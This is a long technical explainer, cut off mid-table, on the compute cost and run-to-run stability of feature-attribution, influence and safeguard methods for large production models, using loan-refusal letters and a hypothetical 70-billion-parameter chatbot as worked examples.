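# Scaling interpretability and robustness methods to large production systems

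## What the methods do and what a production system demands of them

Interpretability methods explain what a machine learning model does, either by identifying which parts of an input drove a prediction or by describing what happens inside the model while it computes one. Robustness methods keep a model working when its input is hostile or unfamiliar. Many techniques of both kinds began on small models, where a few thousand extra runs cost almost nothing. Companies now serve models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to millions of people, and some of these techniques would cost more at that size than the service itself. Other techniques give a different answer on each run, or work in the laboratory but fail on real traffic.

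### A refused loan and a hostile prompt

A US bank that uses a model to score loan applications must follow Regulation B, a rule of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The bank has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant. If it refuses the loan, it must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Under the rule's text, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the bank cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The bank can give a reason such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

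The law requires only a short list of about four inputs. This is easy to produce with an old-fashioned scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and picks the largest shortfalls. A model that combines hundreds of inputs nonlinearly has no points per factor to compare, so feature attribution, the oldest branch of interpretability in commercial use, is needed to estimate how much each input contributed to the refusal.

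The bank cannot use its model's complexity as an excuse for not giving reasons. The CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*, an archived post that the bureau now marks as possibly outdated, stated that creditors may not use technology if they cannot give accurate reasons for the resulting decisions. The CFPB rewrote much of Regulation B in April 2026, but the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* does not list the duty to give reasons among the core changes. Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027, when banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

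The speaker in *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, divides the aims of interpretability into predicting, controlling and understanding models. Prediction can be as simple as training a small classifier on a model's internal activations to tell which language the input is in. The speaker is more sceptical about control, because asking the model for the behaviour in the prompt is simple and hard to beat.

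A robust public chatbot must, for example, refuse to help anyone build a weapon, however cleverly they ask. Its developer typically trains the model to refuse harmful requests and then filters inputs and outputs, which Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes as layered defence. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. That would correspond to a success rate of about 7 percent per attempt if the attempts were independent, which they aren't, because attackers learn from failures. A safeguard can therefore block most individual attacks and still fail against a sophisticated attacker who keeps trying.

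Attackers have other methods too. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks for the US standards institute NIST. For predictive models such as the bank's, it covers evasion (altering an input so that the model misjudges it), poisoning (tampering with the training data) and attacks on privacy. For generative models, according to the OECD's summary, it also covers prompt injection, misuse, and attacks on supply chains and agents.

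### Inside a forward pass

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the model over an input to produce an output is a forward pass. The model starts by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of several heads that work side by side and bring in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector on its own, by way of a large set of units that researchers call neurons. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to it, so that across one layer

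new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

This running vector is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. The vectors the model computes for a token at a given layer are called activations. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine which token comes next.

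The additions matter a good deal for interpretability. Because the stream is a sum, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, note that one can split a final prediction into the contributions of individual components. (The picture is slightly idealised: their equations leave out the normalisation steps that rescale the vectors.)

A backward pass runs from the output towards the input. It computes gradients, which show how the output would change if the weights or the inputs changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, and some interpretability methods use them to find what the output was sensitive to.

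### The cost rule

Nearly all the computation in a forward pass is multiplication by weight matrices. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a dense model, which uses all N of its parameters on every token, needs about 2N operations per token.

The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model*, derives this from the two multiplications required at every weight matrix, each as large as the forward one. One gives the gradient for the weights, and the other gives the gradient for the matrix's inputs, which is used to continue the backward pass through the preceding matrix. Together they take 4N operations per token. Adding the forward pass's 2N gives the 6N operations per training token in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).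 *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open model for code, gives the same count for its linear layers.

The forward pass is a convenient unit of compute. Serving a token takes one unit, and training on it takes three. A method that needs gradients only for inputs or activations can skip the multiplication that computes weight gradients, so its backward pass takes roughly one unit instead of two.

A backward pass needs more memory than serving does, because it reuses activations that a serving system can mostly discard once the next layer has used them. How To Scale Your Model counts roughly 20 intermediate vectors per token per layer, which comes to 84 terabytes for a batch of four million tokens in a 64-layer model of width 8,192. Engineers reduce this by saving only some of the vectors and recomputing the rest, which takes extra operations.

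The rule omits the computation for comparing each token with all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks, N should be the number of parameters each token uses.

### A hypothetical service

Suppose a company runs a dense chatbot model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and activations of width 8,192. These dimensions, and the component counts below, are those of the open-weight 70B model Meta describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Suppose also that the company handles one billion tokens a day, and that an average request has a prompt of 400 tokens and an answer of 100.

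| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Requests per day | 2 million |
| Operations per token (2N) | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Operations per request | 7 × 10¹³ |
| Operations per day | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Average load | about 11,600 tokens per second |
| Residual-stream numbers per token, one vector per layer | 655,360 |
| Attention heads | 5,120 |
| Feed-forward neurons | about 2.3 million |

The rule ignores text length, which is harmless at 500 tokens per request. Even at 8,000 tokens, the length term in the formula from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* adds only about 7.5 percent. But Llama 3.1 models accept up to 128K tokens (*Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment*, 2026), and at that length the term exceeds 2N. For a service that mostly processes whole books, 1.4 × 10²⁰ would be much too low.

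### Waiting, capacity and false alarms

Operators watch latency, the time one request waits, and throughput, the number of tokens or requests the whole system handles per second. Overhead is the extra computation a method adds, as a share of the computation needed to serve the model without it.

High overhead does not always mean a long wait. The model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it has to generate its answer one token at a time. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) therefore counts the prompt as one sequential step and each generated token as another, which makes an average request to the hypothetical service 101 steps long. If a second copy of the model then reads the finished conversation to check it, the overhead is 100 percent, or another 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations a day, but the request grows only to 102 steps. The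 real delay is somewhat more than 1 percent, because a step over 500 tokens takes longer than a step over one. A check that had to run a full extra pass before releasing each token would have about the same overhead if it reused its earlier work, but it would roughly double the wait.

What counts as slow depends on the application. The bank has 30 days to write its letter. The chatbot's user is watching the screen.

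Any safeguard that raises alarms has a false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it flags. Even a rate of 0.4 percent produces about 8,000 false alarms a day in a system that handles two million requests a day. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, or 200 a day, and that the detector catches 90 percent of them. Reviewers then get 180 real cases among about 8,200 alarms, so about one alarm in 45 is correct. If the system blocks flagged requests automatically instead, it turns away about 8,000 legitimate requests a day. For even half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009 percent, and measuring a rate that low requires test sets of at least many tens of thousands of harmless requests.

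### Where the cost grows

Four quantities drive the cost of these methods, and they call for different economies.

The number of input features matters when a method removes inputs and measures how the output changes. For a loan form with 20 fields, removing each field in turn takes 20 extra forward passes, which is negligible. But fields interact (a low income matters more next to a large debt), and a method that tries every combination needs 1,048,576 passes for the same form and about a billion for a form with 30 fields. If each token of a 400-token prompt counts as a feature, the number of combinations has 121 digits, so practical methods have to test a sample of them.

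The compute needed to find which internal components of a model produced an answer also grows with the number of components. For a single request, switching off each attention head of the hypothetical model in turn takes 5,120 forward passes. Doing the same with every neuron takes about 2.3 million, which is more than it takes to serve the entire day's traffic.

A larger model needs more compute for each pass and also has more components to test. Llama 3's largest model has about 50 times the parameters of its smallest (405 billion against 8 billion) and about 16 times the heads, so switching off each head in turn takes around 800 times as much compute. This is one reason a technique that is routine on a small model can be infeasible on a large one.

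Training a better model or studying it before release takes the same amount of compute whether the service later handles a million tokens or a trillion. The compute needed for work on live requests grows with traffic. Its overhead is the number of extra forward passes per request times the share of requests that get them. With overhead limited to 10 percent, the hypothetical company could run the 5,120-pass head analysis on about 39 of its two million daily requests.

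### Three ways to be unstable

An answer can also change for reasons unrelated to the case at hand. These reasons differ enough that fixing one does little to fix the others.

Sampling noise comes from estimating a quantity with random samples. Suppose the true contribution of an applicant's fourth-ranked factor is 0.050, that of the fifth is 0.045, and the bank's method estimates each with a standard error of 0.010. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the method ranks these two factors in the wrong order in a little over a third of runs, and the applicant's letter lists a different fourth reason. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so making it ten times smaller, which would nearly eliminate these swaps, takes a hundred times the computation.

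The bank could get the same letter every time, with less computation, by fixing the seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run. The letter would be no more accurate than before, and rerunning the method would no longer reveal the problem.

When a method relies on trained tools, its results can also depend on the random seed used in training. Two tools of the same kind, trained on the same data with different seeds, can each give perfectly repeatable results that differ from the other's. Drawing more samples when the tools are used won't fix this. Teams can train several copies and trust only the findings that recur, but this multiplies the training compute by the number of copies.

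A method can fail under distribution shift, when the data it is used on differ from the data it was built on. The CFPB's commentary lets a lender calculate its comparison averages while developing the system. If applicants two years later have different incomes and debts, the factors on which a given applicant falls furthest below average may also change, even if the model and that applicant have not. Rerunning or retraining on the old data reproduces the stale result, so only fresh data will expose the problem. The chatbot's attackers often cause the shift deliberately by looking for inputs unlike anything the developer tested, so a false positive rate or detection rate measured on last month's traffic may not hold for their inputs.

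## Attributing a prediction to its input features

The reasons in the bank's letter come from feature attribution. Removing one input at a time takes little compute, but because inputs interact, the measured effect of each one depends on which others are still there. Shapley values deal with this by averaging an input's effect over every possible set of other inputs. For most models that takes far too many forward passes, so practical tools either test a sample of the sets or exploit the model's structure.

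### The Shapley value

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. For a model with k features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all subsets S of the features other than i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when the model is given only the features in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features are placed in random order. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i is added to S.

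Suppose a lender's model predicts the risk of default from income, debt and length of residence, and that for one applicant it gives these figures:

| Features the model has | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Income | 16% |
| Debt | 14% |
| Residence | 12% |
| Income and debt | 30% |
| Income and residence | 18% |
| Debt and residence | 16% |
| All three | 32% |

With three features, subsets of size zero and two get a weight of 1/3, and subsets of size one get 1/6. The Shapley value of income is

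1/3 × (16 − 10) + 1/6 × (30 − 14) + 1/6 × (18 − 12) + 1/3 × (32 − 16) = 11 percentage points

The same calculation gives 9 points for debt and 2 for residence. With the 11 points for income, the total is 22, the gap between this applicant's 32 percent and the average of 10 percent. Income alone adds 6 points and debt alone adds 4, but both together add 20, and the formula splits the extra 10 equally between them.

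Shapley values applied to a model's predictions are usually called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) argues for them because they are consistent, meaning that a feature's score never falls when the model changes to give that feature more effect. Older methods are not consistent. In one of the paper's examples, two small models predict a patient's risk from fever and cough. The second model adds risk whenever the patient coughs, so cough matters more than fever, but an older method gives fever the higher score.

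Three features have eight subsets, but 50 have 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. At one prediction per subset, a computer that made a million predictions a second would need about 36 years to evaluate them all. The actual work is greater, because a model that expects 50 inputs can't run on only three. The usual fix is to fill in the missing values with those of real people in a background dataset and average the predictions. With 100 background rows, each subset takes 100 forward passes.

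### Sampling the subsets

KernelSHAP replaces the full sum with a regression on a sample of subsets. Covert and Lee (2020) describe the procedure in *Improving KernelSHAP*. The program draws a random subset of features, keeps the applicant's values for those, fills in the rest from the background rows and records the average prediction. After n draws, it fits a linear model that predicts the recorded average from which features were kept. The coefficients must add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction for the background rows. These coefficients are the attributions, and they would equal the Shapley values exactly if the regression used every subset.

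The draws are not uniform. A subset of size s gets a weight of

(k − 1) / [ C(k, s) × s × (k − s) ]

where C(k, s) is the number of subsets of that size. On a form with 20 fields, a subset with a single field gets about 49,000 times the weight of any particular subset with ten. Very small and nearly complete subsets say the most about individual features, so the sample leans heavily towards them.

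LIME, another widely used method, also fits a linear model to random variations of the applicant's values. It gives more weight to variations that resemble the real applicant and uses the linear model's coefficients as the explanation. These coefficients are not necessarily equal to the Shapley values.

Two recent experiments show how long the sampling takes. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) ran KernelSHAP with 1,500 subsets and 40 background rows on a model with 12 features. Each explanation needed 60,000 forward passes and took about 2.5 seconds. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 1,024 subsets and 100 background rows on a credit dataset, or roughly 100,000 passes per explanation. Explaining 9,000 predictions took about 24 hours on one data-centre GPU, or 9.6 seconds each. That would be fast enough for a bank that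 sends a few thousand refusals a day and has 30 days to write each letter, but too slow for a company that wants to explain every prediction for millions of customers.

Both methods also query the model about people who may not exist. Filling in an applicant's missing values from someone else's row can produce a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment, and the model's prediction for such a person may mean little. Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues in which an adversary exploits this to make the LIME and SHAP explanations of a biased model look harmless.

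### Exact values for decision trees

Sampling is not necessary for tree ensembles, which are widely used in industry, especially for tables of customer data. A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no tests on single features until the input reaches a leaf, which holds a number. A tree ensemble adds up the numbers from hundreds or thousands of trees.

TreeSHAP, the algorithm of Lundberg and colleagues, considers only the features tested on the path to each leaf, because no others can affect whether an input reaches it. A path of depth D tests at most D features. TreeSHAP walks down each path and tracks what share of all possible feature subsets would reach the current point, with a separate tally for each subset size because the Shapley weights depend on size. When a subset lacks the tested feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training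 data that took it. At the leaf, it removes each feature in turn from the tally to find that feature's contribution.

For T trees with at most L leaves each, this reduces the time needed to explain one prediction from O(TL2ᵏ) to O(TLD²), where O means that the time grows in proportion to the expression. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. The result is exact, given that way of handling missing features, so it is the same every time.

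TreeSHAP takes O(MTLD²) time to explain M rows, and M can be very large at a big company. *Fast TreeSHAP* (Yang, 2021) describes a LinkedIn model that predicts which members will buy a premium subscription. The model has 400 trees of depth 12 and scores 20 million members a week. Yang estimated that explaining a week's scores with TreeSHAP would take 14.7 hours on a 100-core server, or slightly more than a quarter of a core-second per member. Yang extrapolated this figure from single-core tests on 10,000 rows and cautions that it may not be very accurate.

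Explaining a prediction takes far more computation than making it. To score one member, each tree follows a single path of at most D tests. TreeSHAP visits all L leaves of the tree and takes up to D² steps at each, so the ratio is roughly L × D. The depth-12 models in Yang's tests average about 780 leaves per tree, so one explanation takes as much computation as thousands of forward passes. This is much less than KernelSHAP requires, but still a lot for 20 million people.

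Yang offers two faster versions of TreeSHAP, whose values match the original's to within about 10⁻¹³. Fast TreeSHAP v1 tracks only subsets of the features whose tests the input passes on a given path. On average, the input passes half of them, which halves the work twice, so in theory the running time falls to a quarter. In practice, v1 ran about 1.5 times as fast on medium and larger models, probably because the rest of the program also takes time. It uses no more memory than the original.

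Fast TreeSHAP v2 uses more memory to run faster. Much of the calculation at each leaf depends only on the tree, not the person, so v2 does it once for all 2ᴰ subsets of features on the path and stores the results in a table. Explaining a person's prediction then mostly involves looking up those results. The total running time becomes O(TL2ᴰD + MTLD), where the first term is for building the table and the second is for using it.

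Building the table saves time once M exceeds about 2ᴰ⁺¹/D, which is 22 rows at depth 6 and 2,341 at depth 14. At LinkedIn's depth of 12 the formula gives 683 rows, and in Yang's test of a depth-12 model v2 became faster at around 500. For 10,000 rows, v2 ran 2.5 to 3 times as fast as the original on most medium and large models. At depth 16 it ran only about twice as fast, because building the table took a much larger share of the time, and one table reached 1.76 gigabytes.

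LinkedIn is a good fit for v2 because the company retrains the model only twice a year and could reuse the same table every week. Yang estimates that the table would take 12 gigabytes of disk space, that the program would need only about 30 megabytes in memory at a time, and that the weekly run would drop from 14.7 hours to 4.9.

GPUs offer a larger gain. *GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2020) splits the ensemble into separate root-to-leaf paths and assigns each to a small group of GPU threads. GPU threads run in bundles of 32, and a path of depth 8 would leave most of a bundle idle, so the program first packs several paths into each bundle. One V100 GPU ran 13 to 19 times as fast as 40 CPU cores on medium and large models, but gave little or no gain on small ones.

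Eight of these GPUs explained 1.2 million rows a second with a model of 100 trees of depth 8. Mitchell and colleagues estimate that matching this speed would take 6,850 CPU cores. By the TLD² rule, LinkedIn's model needs roughly 30 times as much work per row, so the same machine might process 20 million members in around ten minutes. This crude extrapolation suggests that hardware matters more here than the choice between v1 and v2.

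With fewer than about 180 rows, the 40 CPU cores finished before the GPU, because starting work on the GPU takes time. A weekly run over all members should use the GPU, but the CPU is probably better for explaining a single applicant's prediction.

### One service for every kind of model

Amazon launched SageMaker Clarify in December 2020 to explain predictions and measure bias in whatever models customers run on its platform. Hardt, Chen and colleagues (2021) write in *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* that the team chose KernelSHAP because it works with any model that outputs a score and needs no access to the model's internals. The team knew that TreeSHAP would be more efficient for tree models, but accepted the slower method because a cloud provider can't assume that its customers use trees.

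KernelSHAP sends the model many artificial inputs. Sending these to the servers that handle real customers would slow the service down and contaminate the statistics that operators use to monitor it. Clarify therefore starts separate copies of the model for each job and shuts them down afterwards. This adds network traffic between the explainer and the model, and a few minutes of start-up time. The requests can still overload the temporary servers, so Clarify uses a batch size tuned by experiment and waits longer after each failed request before retrying.

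Hardt and colleagues measured the running time on copies of a German dataset of loan applications:

| Applications explained | Time on one machine | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 minutes | $0.13 |
| 10,000 | 90 minutes | $0.71 |
| 100,000 | 811 minutes | $6.43 |

The cost is trivial, but 13.5 hours is a long wait for a report. With two machines for the explainer and two for the model, the largest job took 3 hours and 17 minutes and cost less. Doubling the hardware cut the time by a factor of four because the new program also used processor cores that the original had left idle. Adding explainer machines helped only while the model could keep up. One model server for every one or two explainer machines worked well, but at one for every ten, the model became the bottleneck.

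Early versions split the work into tasks that took an hour each, so a failure wasted up to an hour of computing, and machines stood idle while the last few tasks finished. Smaller tasks fixed this for explanations, which need a lot of processing. Bias measurements, which need a lot of memory, worked better in large chunks, so the team had to tune the two separately.

Most customers never came near these limits. Half of explanation jobs finished within 5 minutes and 99 percent within 103. Configuration caused more trouble than speed, because early users had to write a settings file by hand and often got it wrong. Hardt and colleagues concluded that they could not rely on documentation and built a menu-driven interface instead. The interface, automatic configuration and other improvements helped cut failed jobs by 75 percent.

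The lender Zopa uses Clarify for fraud detection. It runs its fraud model in real time but computes the explanations in a separate analytical system, where a delay does no harm. For each suspicious application, data scientists pass the features with the highest SHAP values to an underwriter.

Clarify also monitors feature attributions after launch. It averages the size of each feature's attributions over recent data, ranks the features, and compares the ranking with the one from before launch using normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). To calculate this score, it divides each feature's original importance by log₂(position + 1), where position is the feature's place in the new ranking, adds up the results, and divides the total by what the original ranking would give. A score of 1 means the ranking hasn't changed, and a score below 0.90 triggers an alert.

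This threshold is more lenient than it sounds. Suppose, as in the example above, that the average importances were 11 for income, 9 for debt and 2 for residence. If debt overtook income, the score would be 0.96 and would not trigger an alert, even though the bank's main reason for refusing people had changed. If residence jumped to first place, the score would fall to 0.76 and trigger one. The alert therefore catches large changes in the ranking but misses swaps between features of similar importance. That may be the right choice for a monitoring system, because sampling noise also produces such swaps.

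### Different reasons on different runs

Hwang and colleagues give the example of a neural network that refuses a loan with high confidence. One KernelSHAP run ranks the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the most important features. A second run, with the same model and the same applicant, ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest. The lists share no features, so an applicant trying to improve her chances would act quite differently depending on which one she received.

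Some of this variation comes from the random choice of subsets. *Improving KernelSHAP* shows that the variance of the estimates falls in proportion to 1/n, so the standard error falls in proportion to 1/√n. Take the earlier applicant, whose fourth and fifth factors contribute 0.050 and 0.045, and suppose that the standard error of 0.010 came from 1,000 sampled subsets. More sampling then has this effect:

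| Subsets sampled | Standard error | One run ranks them wrongly | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 36% | 46% |
| 4,000 | 0.005 | 24% | 36% |
| 16,000 | 0.0025 | 8% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.02% | 0.04% |

With 100 background rows, the last line takes ten million forward passes for one letter.

The choice of background rows also adds noise to KernelSHAP, which the usual account of its randomness omits. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) attributes the randomness to the choice of subsets. It reports that 20 explanations of one input, with a budget of 200 samples, had an average overlap of only 0.74 between their sets of relevant features, where 1 would mean identical sets. But one of the credit datasets that Hwang and colleagues used has ten features, so their budget of 1,024 covers every subset. Any remaining variation between runs on that dataset must come from which 100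 people are used to supply values for the features left out of each subset.

Hwang and colleagues also compared the effects of rerunning the explainer and retraining the model. Retraining usually changed the explanations more on small datasets, while rerunning the explainer changed them more on large ones. High confidence in the prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation. They warn that the distance between two lists of attributions, a common measure of stability, can be small even when the top features have changed, because small shifts in the attributions can reorder the features.

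LIME's attributions also vary between runs on the same input. *S-LIME* (2021) reports 100 runs on one input, each with 1,000 random variations, in which only three features were consistently in the top five, and even their order changed. Patel found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than KernelSHAP on the same 120 people. However, KernelSHAP made 12 times as many calls to the model, so the comparison is weak evidence of which would be more consistent with an equal number of calls. More samples would help, but *BayLIME* (2020) notes that they may be impractical where a system has to respond quickly.

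Engineers often group ages into bands before giving them to a model. Patel's main experiment shows that this can change feature scores in a way that more sampling doesn't remove. Patel took a fixed model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a band. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 percent of people. But depending on the bands, between 45 and 94 percent kept the same predicted class while their KernelSHAP score for age changed by more than it did in nearly all reruns. The ranking of features hardly changed, so the problem matters less for a bank whose letter lists reasons without numbers.

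Different methods can also disagree about the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues, cited by both Patel and Hwang et al., named this the disagreement problem. According to Patel, they found that practitioners resolve such conflicts with ad hoc rules of thumb. Recent evidence counts against simply trusting whatever several methods agree on.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested three attribution methods on features inside GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters. A small network used these features to judge whether a film review was positive. The methods' rankings agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. The study then altered each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference between the words "wonderful" and "awful" changed. The attributions' correlation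 with the size of this change was 0.28 at best. This mismatch is partly due to the study's design, since the attributions explain the small network and the interventions act on GPT-2 itself. The study also covered only one task on one small model. Still, the methods shared most of their errors, so their agreement was poor evidence that they were right.

### Steadier estimates for less work

A team that uses KernelSHAP can estimate how noisy its attributions are. Covert and Lee suggest computing several estimates from smaller samples during the run and using their spread to calculate the error of the final estimate. The program can then stop when the largest standard error falls below, say, 1 percent of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions, and it can forecast how many subsets that will take. If the gap is 0.20 and 1,000 subsets leave an error of 0.010, the error is 5 percent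 of the gap. Reaching 1 percent takes 25 times as many subsets, or 25,000.

Even then, the fourth and fifth factors in the example above would come out in the wrong order in about 4 percent of runs. The stopping rule is based on the whole range of attributions, not on the small difference that determines which of the two factors the letter lists. A lender would do better to keep sampling until it can distinguish the last reason listed from the first one omitted, and to have a policy for near-ties, where the distinction may not be worth the computation.

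Paired sampling reduces the number of samples needed. Each time it draws a subset of features, it also tests the complement, the set of all the features left out. Each feature is then present in exactly half of the tests, and some of the random errors cancel. Covert and Lee found that this reached the same accuracy with about a ninth of the samples on average, though the reduction ranged from 2.5-fold on a cancer dataset to almost 14-fold on the German loan data. At the average reduction, the 25,000 subsets would fall to about 2,800. *Shapley Values* (2025) later proved that pairing helps.

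Neither remedy reduces the noise from the background rows. Hwang and colleagues cite a study in which going from 100 to 1,000 rows made explanations more stable but took more computation. They also tried replacing the random rows with a few cluster centres that summarise the data. The explanations varied less from run to run but could differ sharply from those based on the full training data, because the cluster centres describe a different population.

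FastSHAP avoids sampling at explanation time by training a second neural network, the explainer, to output all the attributions for an input in one forward pass. Training adjusts the explainer so that its attributions for random inputs better account for the model's predictions on random subsets of their features. This doesn't require computing the correct Shapley values. FastSHAP uses the same regression as KernelSHAP, but fits one network to the whole dataset instead of running a separate fit for each input.

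FastSHAP moves the computation from each explanation to a single training run. If training took a billion forward passes of the original model and KernelSHAP takes 100,000 per explanation, FastSHAP would use less computation overall after about 10,000 explanations. The trained explainer also gives the same answer every time for a given input. But that answer includes any errors the network learned, and more computation at explanation time won't reduce them. Those errors can vary with the training seed and grow under distribution shift. A sensible precaution is to compare the explainer's answers each week with long KernelSHAP runs on a few randomly chosen cases.

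### Neural networks and long prompts

Sampling is harder with language models because each forward pass takes a lot of compute and a prompt has hundreds of inputs. Gradients avoid this problem because one backward pass computes them for every input, however many there are.

The gradient at a single point can mislead, though. Once a model is nearly certain of its answer, small changes to the input make almost no difference, and even a decisive word may have a gradient close to zero. Integrated gradients gets around this by starting from a neutral baseline, such as a prompt whose token vectors are all zero, and moving in a straight line to the real input. The attribution for input i is

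(xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line from b to x

where x is the real input, b the baseline and f the output. For a token, one adds up the results over all the numbers in its vector. With an exact average, the attributions sum to the difference between the output at x and the output at b.

In practice, a program computes the gradient at evenly spaced points. Xie and Al-Moubayed use 50 steps. Each step takes a forward pass and a backward pass without weight gradients, which together use about as much compute as two forward passes. The total is therefore equivalent to about 100 forward passes, regardless of the prompt's length.

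With overhead limited to 10 percent, the hypothetical chatbot company has the equivalent of 200,000 full requests a day to spend on explanations:

| Method | Forward passes per explanation | Explanations per day |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at one point, multiplied by the input | 2 | 100,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 100 | 2,000 |
| Removing each of 400 prompt tokens in turn | 400 | 500 |
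| KernelSHAP, 1,500 subsets, blanks for missing tokens | 1,500 | 133 |

These figures are for explaining the answer as a whole. Explaining each of its 100 tokens separately could take up to 100 times as much work.

Integrated gradients has no sampling noise, but its results depend on the baseline, and text has no obviously neutral one. The points it evaluates between the baseline and the input don't correspond to real text. Like every method in the table, it gives one score per token, so the scores don't show how words combine in a phrase such as "not bad".

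Finding such combinations by brute force is impractical because a prompt of 400 tokens contains 79,800 pairs and about 10.6 million triples. SPEX, a search method for interactions, relies on the assumption that only a few combinations matter much. It blanks out different parts of the prompt and records how the output changes. One can write the output as a sum with one term for each possible combination of tokens, and the task is to find the few large terms.

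SPEX chooses its masks so that the terms fall into a limited number of groups, each of which it can measure as a single total. When a group contains just one large term, SPEX can identify the tokens involved from how the total changes under slightly different masks. The decoding uses techniques from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal. SPEX then subtracts the identified term from the other measurements, which often makes another term identifiable.

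ProxySPEX also assumes that when three tokens matter together, some of the pairs and single tokens among them usually matter too. Decision trees are good at finding this kind of pattern because they add one feature at a time. So ProxySPEX blanks out random parts of the prompt, trains a tree ensemble to predict the language model's output from which parts remain, and extracts the important combinations from the trees. Yang mentions a similar method for tabular data, MASHAP, which trains a tree ensemble to imitate any model and then runs TreeSHAP on the ensemble.

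Training the trees costs very little compared with running a 70-billion-parameter model, so the number of masked prompts determines the cost of each explanation. Within its budget, the company could explain ten requests a day using 20,000 masked prompts for each, or a hundred using 2,000. The trees explain the language model only to the extent that they imitate it, which the company can check by comparing their predictions with the model's outputs on masked prompts held out of training.

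## Tracing a model's output to its training data

Feature attribution links an answer to parts of the prompt, but when a chatbot gives harmful advice, its developer may also want to know which training documents the model learned the advice from. The direct test is to retrain the model without a suspect document and see whether the answer changes. That takes a full training run per document, and a large model's training set can contain billions of documents. Influence functions use gradients from a single trained model to estimate how removing a document would change the answer.

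### The influence function

The influence of a training example z on a model's answer is

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, f is the log-probability of the answer, L is the loss (how badly the model predicts the example), and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over the training set. It describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction.

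Giving z more weight in training would push the parameters in the direction that lowers z's loss. The other examples limit how far the parameters would move, because their loss rises as the parameters leave their current values. The inverse of H accounts for this. If the loss curves 100 times as sharply along one parameter as along another, the same push moves the first parameter a hundredth as far. The query's gradient then converts the movement into a change in the answer's log-probability.

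H has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which take up 128 exabytes at two bytes each. Inverting it would take on the order of 5 × 10²⁹ operations, which would keep the hypothetical chatbot service's computers busy for about ten million years.

Older methods avoid inverting H by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and the query's gradient in small steps. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) reports that the usual algorithm, LiSSA, often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. LiSSA also has to start again for every query.

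A second obstacle is that computing the gradient for a training example takes as much compute as training on it, so scoring the whole training set takes as much as training on it once. If the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 was, tracing a single output would take as much compute as handling 123 years of the service's traffic.

### Storing the gradients

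The training gradients don't depend on the query, so a team could compute them once and store them. But each gradient has one number for every parameter. The table shows the storage needed for an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per number. The last column is for C4, a public corpus of web text.

| Stored for each example | One example | One million examples | 365 million examples (C4) |
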